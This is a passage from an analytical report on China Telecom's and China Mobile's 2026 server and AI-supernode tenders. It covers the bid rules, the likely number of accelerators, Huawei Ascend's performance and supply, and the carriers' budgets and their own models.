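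The partners would also face more price risk than in the earlier example, where memory made up 30% of their costs. With memory at 53% of the price, a 10% rise in memory prices would take more than 60% of that gross margin.

Factors other than memory may also limit supply. In the x86 lot of China Mobile's July tender, UNIS Huashan was due to receive 70%, the usual share for first place when there are two winners, under the rules described in C114通信网's *中国移动部件焕新服务器集采，规模为23062台* (2026). China Mobile gave it 55% because it could supply only about that much, and raised Inspur's share to 45%. The order did not include new memory, so a shortage of processors or mainboards is a plausible reason, though the limit may have been UNIS Huashan's own production capacity.

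### Whether China Telecom still buys Intel or AMD servers

China Telecom's 2024 tender included many servers outside the G series, and the company could order from it through 2025. Its branches may therefore have received new Intel or AMD servers recently.

No 2026 China Telecom tender for Intel servers is publicly known. Its cloud subsidiary asked for C86 machines in September, although cloud customers are among the most likely to want Intel. A large Intel lot would probably have attracted attention, as China Unicom's did.

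Higher prices explain much of the fall from 156,000 servers to 40,000, and lower spending explains the rest, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean that China Telecom now buys the missing machines elsewhere. At the June average price, the 2024 total of 17.7 billion yuan would have bought only about 62,000 servers. China Telecom's bids in June totalled 11.46 billion yuan, about a third less than in 2024. This decrease fits the company's plan to cut total capital spending while putting more money into AI.

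Smaller purchases are harder to rule out. Provincial branches and subsidiaries can run their own tenders, and a branch that needs a few Intel servers to expand an old billing system would attract no press coverage. China Telecom still runs servers with US processors that it bought in earlier years, and these need spare parts and sometimes replacement processors.

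## China Telecom's November 2026 tender for AI clusters

China Telecom's June order was for general-purpose servers, and the company is buying its AI hardware separately. On 16 November 2026 it opened a tender for 5,248 AI servers with a price ceiling of 25.788 billion yuan (about $3.8 billion), more than twice the ceiling of the June order.

### How much of the June order is for AI

Little of the June order is directly for AI, but its CPU servers could do some of the work that supports AI models. Before training, CPUs remove duplicates and damaged files from the data and cut the text into tokens, the short pieces that a language model processes. Once the model is in use, CPUs queue the requests and assign each one to an accelerator. AI servers have their own CPUs for much of this, so the June machines are more likely to do the jobs that don't have to run on an AI server.

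AI agents create many such jobs. Suppose a customer asks an agent why a phone bill went up. The model, running on accelerators, writes a database query, and a CPU server runs it. The model then writes a short program to compare two months of charges, and a CPU server runs that too. If China Telecom handled ten million such tasks a day and reserved two CPU cores for ten minutes each time, it would need on average

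10,000,000 × 2 × 600 ÷ 86,400 ≈ 139,000 cores,

or about 870 servers with two 80-core processors each. A daytime peak three times as high would take 2,600 servers, 6.5% of the order. Agents would have to be far busier than this to fill most of the machines.

China Telecom has not publicly said what the servers are for. Some Chinese coverage, including 智东西's *116亿元国产算力大单！大华股份拿下26.3亿* (2026), treats them as part of the carriers' AI spending but gives no evidence of their use.

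The same article's fuller list of the June candidates includes a sixth company in the Arm lot, the Phytium server maker China Great Wall, which explains Liu's count of six. Great Wall was probably a reserve without a share, as Lenovo apparently was in the C86 lot. Changjiang's 20% in third place would fit a split of 30%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 10% among five winners. China Mobile divided a purchase that way in October.

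Great Wall's place on the list suggests that Phytium servers were eligible. If Great Wall did receive a share, and lower-ranked companies received smaller shares, it would supply at most a sixth of the Arm lot, or about 4,670 servers. Kunpeng processors would still be in about 58% of the 40,000 machines, provided the other five companies offered them.

### How a supernode works

An ordinary AI server usually has eight accelerators joined by fast links, and a much slower network connects it to other servers. The slower network becomes a problem when a model is too large for one server. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers it learns in training, takes up 1,000 gigabytes if each parameter is stored in one byte. Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerator has 128 gigabytes of memory, so eight of them have 1,024 gigabytes, which leaves almost no room for the data needed for each user's conversation.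 When the model is spread over several servers, the accelerators have to exchange partial results many times for every token, and they wait whenever the network is slow.

A supernode extends the fast links to accelerators in other servers. It also gives all their memory a single set of addresses, so the servers behave like one computer, according to the definition in C114通信网's *52160卡、近300亿元！中国移动启动第二批新一代AI超节点集采* (2026). An accelerator can read another server's memory by address, much as it reads its own, without the CPUs at both ends packing the data into messages.

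Huawei's engineers described one such system in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo and colleagues, 2025). The system has 384 Ascend 910C accelerators and 192 Kunpeng CPUs in 48 servers. Each accelerator can send 392 gigabytes a second over the supernode's own links, compared with 50 over the ordinary network.

Larger clusters connect several supernodes through ordinary switches. China Telecom wants switches that support RoCE, which lets one server write directly into another's memory over Ethernet, the standard network technology in data centres. The required speed is 800 gigabits (100 gigabytes) a second, well below that of the links inside Huawei's supernode.

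### What China Telecom is asking for

The most detailed account of the tender is 中金在线's *和众汇富研究手记：258亿电信超节点集采落地* (2026), an investor note that relies partly on a telecoms trade paper. Besides the servers, the tender covers 110 storage systems, 374 switches, and assembling, tuning and testing the clusters. China Telecom wants two models of server, one for clusters of up to 1,024 accelerators and one for up to 256. Both cool their chips with cold plates, which are metal blocks with liquid running through them. The suppliers will deliver in batches to several places as orders come in.

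None of the coverage gives the number of accelerators per server. Eight is the most likely figure. In August, China Mobile bought Ascend supernodes with 3,840 accelerators in 480 nodes, or eight in each, as reported in 快科技's *33.5亿元！中国移动再次加码华为昇腾* (2026). At that ratio, China Telecom's tender covers

5,248 × 8 = 41,984 accelerators,

exactly enough for 41 clusters of 1,024 or 164 clusters of 256.

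The evaluators rank the bids by a combined score, so the second-ranked company may have bid less than the first. If there are two winners, the first gets about 70% of the order when the second's evaluated price is at least 90% of its own, and about 60% when it is lower. For example, if the top-ranked company bids 25 billion yuan, a second-ranked bid of 24 billion would win about 30% of the order, and one of 22 billion about 40%. A company that expects to come second on quality can therefore win more of the order by cutting its price sharply. The tender allows up to five winners, according to Global Times' *GT Voice* (2026), an editorial column in a Chinese state newspaper. The shares for three or more winners have not been reported.

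Only manufacturers may bid; agents and joint bids are not allowed. Huawei makes complete supernodes, so it could bid under its own name, though it has left the carriers' recent large orders to its partners.

The winners must also show that their machines work together as a cluster. China Telecom will not accept a product that fails the joint performance test, and the supplier pays for the test whether or not the product passes. The test protects China Telecom from a common problem with AI clusters, in which 1,024 accelerators do much less than 1,024 times the work of one because they spend too long waiting for each other. A single fault can also stop a whole training run. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia accelerators in 2024, it counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same failure rate per accelerator, a cluster of 1,024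 would stop about every two days. The available accounts don't give the test's pass mark or length, so it is hard to judge how demanding the test is.

Bids are due at 10:00 on 7 December 2026. As of 5 December, no bidders or prices were known. China Mobile took 29 days from notice to candidate list for its October supernode purchase. If China Telecom takes as long, its list would come out in mid-December.

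### The tender and China Telecom's budget

China Telecom plans about 73 billion yuan of capital spending in 2026, 35% of it on computing infrastructure, up from 25% in 2025, according to 中金在线. The table compares the two tenders with that plan.

| | June 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | 40,000 | 5,248 |
| Ceiling (yuan) | 11.55 billion | 25.788 billion, with tax |
| Ceiling per server (yuan) | 289,000 | 4.91 million |
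| Ceiling as a share of 2026 capital spending | 16% | 35% |

An AI server can therefore cost up to 17 times as much as a June server. The real ratio is somewhat lower because the November ceiling also covers storage, switches and services.

The November ceiling is slightly more than the whole computing budget for 2026:

73 billion × 0.35 = 25.55 billion yuan.

But most of the money will have to come from the 2027 budget. China Telecom will open the bids in December and has already spent much of its 2026 budget. Computing took 48% of its capital spending in the first half, according to 东方财富网's *超节点招标密集落地 两大运营商超550亿元算力集采来袭* (2026). That is about 15.6 billion of the 32.4 billion yuan it spent, which leaves about 10 billion for the second half if the company keeps to its plan. However, the two reports may define computing differently, and China Telecom could exceed the planned 35%. Caixin describes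 China Telecom's and China Mobile's tenders as a way to secure equipment across two budget years.

Together the two ceilings come to 37.3 billion yuan. If capital spending stays at 73 billion yuan in 2027, that is about a quarter of the total for 2026 and 2027. More than two thirds of the money is for AI, so the November awards will have more effect than the June awards on which suppliers' technology China Telecom depends on.

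### China Mobile's supernodes and the Kunpeng partners

China Mobile has already completed a similar tender. It sought 20,480 accelerators at the end of September and published five candidates on 28 October. 智东西 gives their allocations:

| Company | Accelerators | Share | Candidate in China Telecom's June Arm lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huakun Zhenyu | 6,144 | 30% | Yes |
| Powerleader | 5,120 | 25% | Yes |
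| Huaqi Zhihui | 4,096 | 20% | No |
| Baixin | 3,072 | 15% | Yes |
| Digital China (神州鲲泰) | 2,048 | 10% | No |

All five sell Kunpeng servers. Huaqi Zhihui, a subsidiary of the surveillance camera maker Dahua, builds its machines with Kunpeng and Ascend chips, and China Mobile owns more than 5% of Dahua. Changjiang, another June winner, is not in the table but won more than 700 million yuan of supernode orders from China Mobile in a separate purchase, according to 证券时报's *超7亿元！长江计算中标中国移动人工智能超节点设备采购项目*. The companies that sell Huawei's CPUs to the carriers are largely the same ones that sell its accelerators.

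The five bids ranged from 11.599 to 11.702 billion yuan, a difference of less than 1%. The narrow range is further evidence that Huawei's partners have little room to undercut each other. In June, Huakun Zhenyu's bid of 8.149 billion yuan for China Telecom's Arm lot was also almost identical to the average of the winning bids.

C114通信网 puts the average at about 570,000 yuan per accelerator, including a share of the switches and storage. This price probably excludes tax. Huaqi Zhihui's contract is worth about 2.63 billion yuan, or 642,000 per accelerator, which is 13% more and matches the rate of value-added tax. If each of China Telecom's servers has eight accelerators, its ceiling with tax comes to

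25.788 billion ÷ 41,984 ≈ 614,000 yuan per accelerator,

about 4% below China Mobile's price. China Telecom also needs less other equipment, with one switch for every 112 accelerators where China Mobile has one for every 46. The close match supports the guess of eight per server, but does not prove it. Sixteen per server would give 307,000 yuan, and China Mobile paid less than 335,000 per accelerator in its two Ascend purchases up to August.

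The jump in China Mobile's price between August and October could come from a newer chip, since the company called the October machines "new-generation". More expensive memory, or the storage and switches in the October order, could also explain part of it.

On 20 November China Mobile opened a second tender, for 52,160 accelerators, with six or seven winners to be chosen. At the October price, the accelerators would cost nearly 30 billion yuan before tax. 中金在线 had called China Telecom's tender the largest single supernode purchase by a carrier, but it was probably the largest for only four days.

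### Which chips could qualify

The tender sets minimums for computing power, memory and link speed, but the press has not reported them, so it is impossible to check whether a particular chip meets them. The tender's title calls the machines "N series", which none of the coverage explains. The accounts of the notice do not explicitly say that it is limited to domestic chips.

Even so, Nvidia's chances are poor. Reuters reported in November 2025 that Chinese authorities had told new data centres with state funding to use only domestic AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove any foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and officials would decide on more advanced projects case by case. The text of the rule is not public, and it is unclear whether it covers China Telecom, which is state-owned but can pay for data centres from its own revenue. The approved-chip list, which has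 included AI accelerators since May 2026, does not directly bind carriers.

The United States has restricted exports of Nvidia's best accelerators to China since 2022. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, an older model, so American controls alone cannot explain why a Chinese buyer would refuse Nvidia chips. China Telecom has its own reason to refuse them, a policy that its chairman, Ke Ruiwen, calls "domestic chips train domestic models" (国芯训国模).

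Inspur, Alibaba, H3C, ZTE and Baidu could compete with Huawei. All five have launched supernodes since September, 证券时报 reported. H3C's UniPoD S80000 comes in sizes from 32 to 1,024 accelerators and can expand to 16,384, so it covers both of China Telecom's cluster sizes. Baidu and Alibaba design their own accelerators, while server makers such as H3C and Inspur usually buy theirs. The five winners at China Mobile all had ties to Huawei, but China Telecom likes to have a second supplier, as its June C86 lot showed.

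Which products qualify depends on whether "1,024" means that one supernode must link all 1,024 accelerators directly. If it does, Huawei's 384-chip system is too small. Its newer Atlas 950, which Xu presented in 2025 with up to 8,192 accelerators, would be large enough, as would H3C's largest model. If China Telecom accepts several smaller supernodes joined by switches, many more products qualify.

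If Ascend won the November tender, Huawei would receive about 10.4 billion yuan before tax, compared with 3.3 billion from the June order. Both figures assume that partners have a gross margin of 8.58% and that half of their costs go to Huawei, one of the cases used for the Arm lot. Huawei would probably also supply the CPUs. At the CloudMatrix ratio of four Kunpeng processors for every eight accelerators, the tender would need almost 21,000 Kunpeng processors, over a third as many as the Arm lot.

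### How good Ascend is, and how many Huawei can make

In April 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis published the best-known outside comparison of Huawei's and Nvidia's supernodes. Both companies have since announced newer systems, so the comparison covers the generation that China Telecom already uses.

| | Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | Nvidia GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | 384 Ascend 910C | 72 Blackwell |
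| Computing power (16-bit) | 300 petaflops | 180 petaflops |
| Electricity | about 559 kW | about 145 kW |

Huawei's machine is about 1.7 times as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell machine, but it needs more than five times as many chips, because each Ascend has less than a third of a Blackwell's computing power. It also uses 2.3 times as much electricity for the same amount of calculation. The brokerage Huachuang Securities, quoted by Securities Times (证券时报), likewise describes supernodes as a way to partly make up for weaker chips.

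China Telecom can live with the electricity. At the CloudMatrix rate, 41,984 accelerators would draw

41,984 ÷ 384 × 0.559 ≈ 61 megawatts.

China Telecom has 16 data centre campuses in the hundred-megawatt class. At 0.5 yuan per kilowatt-hour, the electricity to run the clusters continuously for a year would cost about 270 million yuan, roughly 1% of the tender's ceiling. The number of chips is a more serious constraint than power, because Huawei has to make several accelerators to match one of Nvidia's.

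Global Times presents the tender as evidence that Chinese chips can support the country's AI industry, and calls the idea that smuggled American chips could power an industry of this size "absurd". The size of the orders makes it unlikely that China's carriers depend on smuggling, but it does not show that smuggling is rare elsewhere. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced a guilty plea in a scheme to export at least $160 million of Nvidia accelerators, some of them to China. As an example of domestic success, the column cites a centre in Wuxi where 2,000 accelerators from Moore Threads, a Chinese chip company, run at close to full capacity. China Telecom probably wants about 20 times as many. The tender has no bidders yet, so it is evidence of demand but not of how well any chip performs.

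Outsiders have been more sceptical. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the AI company DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Ascend chips but hit persistent technical problems, so it went back to Nvidia for training and used Ascend for inference, the running of a finished model. In December 2025 Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who supports export controls, estimated that the chips Huawei made in 2026 would have about 4% of the total computing power of Nvidia's. Both assessments are a year or more old, and Huawei has since brought its next chips forward.

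Even a small share of Nvidia's output could be enough for the carriers. China Telecom's tender and China Mobile's two add up to

41,984 + 20,480 + 52,160 = 114,624 accelerators.

Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026. If Huawei met that target and matched it in 2027, the three orders would take about a tenth of its output over the two years. China Mobile gave its October suppliers only 30 days to deliver, which suggests that they had chips in stock or a firm promise from Huawei.

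But companies outside telecoms are buying accelerators too. Shanghai Pudong Development Bank awarded about 280 million yuan in contracts for Ascend supernodes on 20 November, and China's internet companies also need accelerators. Among the carriers, China Mobile alone plans to invest more than 100 billion yuan in computing in 2027. High-bandwidth memory may be the component in shortest supply. Each accelerator needs stacks of it, but the United States restricted its export to China in December 2024, and Chinese manufacturers are still building up production. Even if SMIC has enough capacity to make the processors, Huawei could run short of memory.

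### China Telecom's own models

China Telecom has trained large models on Chinese chips for several years. In September 2024 its AI institute released TeleChat2-115B, a 115-billion-parameter model trained entirely on domestic hardware. The company trained its latest model, Xing-4.1, on a cluster of 10,000 Ascend 910C accelerators using MindSpore, Huawei's software for building and training models. IT之家 reported this from Ke's speech at a conference in Guangzhou on 4 December 2026.

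Xing-4.1 is good evidence that Ascend can now handle a long training run, which DeepSeek reportedly could not complete on Ascend in 2025. The model's quality is less clear. The company says it ranks among the leading Chinese general-purpose models at coding and agent tasks, but IT之家 does not name the tests or give scores. The training time and the number of failures would also help a buyer judge the chips, but neither is public. A company can get a good result from weaker hardware by using more of it for longer.

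China Telecom probably needs more of the new hardware for running models than for training them. Its services processed more than 120 trillion tokens in October, or about 45 million a second, and the volume had grown fifteenfold since the start of the year. Its AI computing capacity was 118.8 exaflops in the middle of 2026, with about 94% in use, according to 中金在线. If the capacity figure counts 16-bit calculations, 41,984 Ascend 910Cs would add about 33 exaflops, or 28%. The 94% is weaker evidence of a shortage than it seems, because a carrier can count a rented accelerator as in use even when it is idle.

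China Telecom now has six domestic clusters of 10,000 accelerators each. Ke said the company would build further supernode clusters with a variety of chips, so it may not want to rely on Ascend alone. Each additional type of chip requires China Telecom's engineers to adapt and tune their models for different software, much as they do when moving ordinary programs from x86 to Arm. For a model that serves millions of users, that effort could be worthwhile if it gives the company a credible alternative when Huawei raises prices or delivers late.
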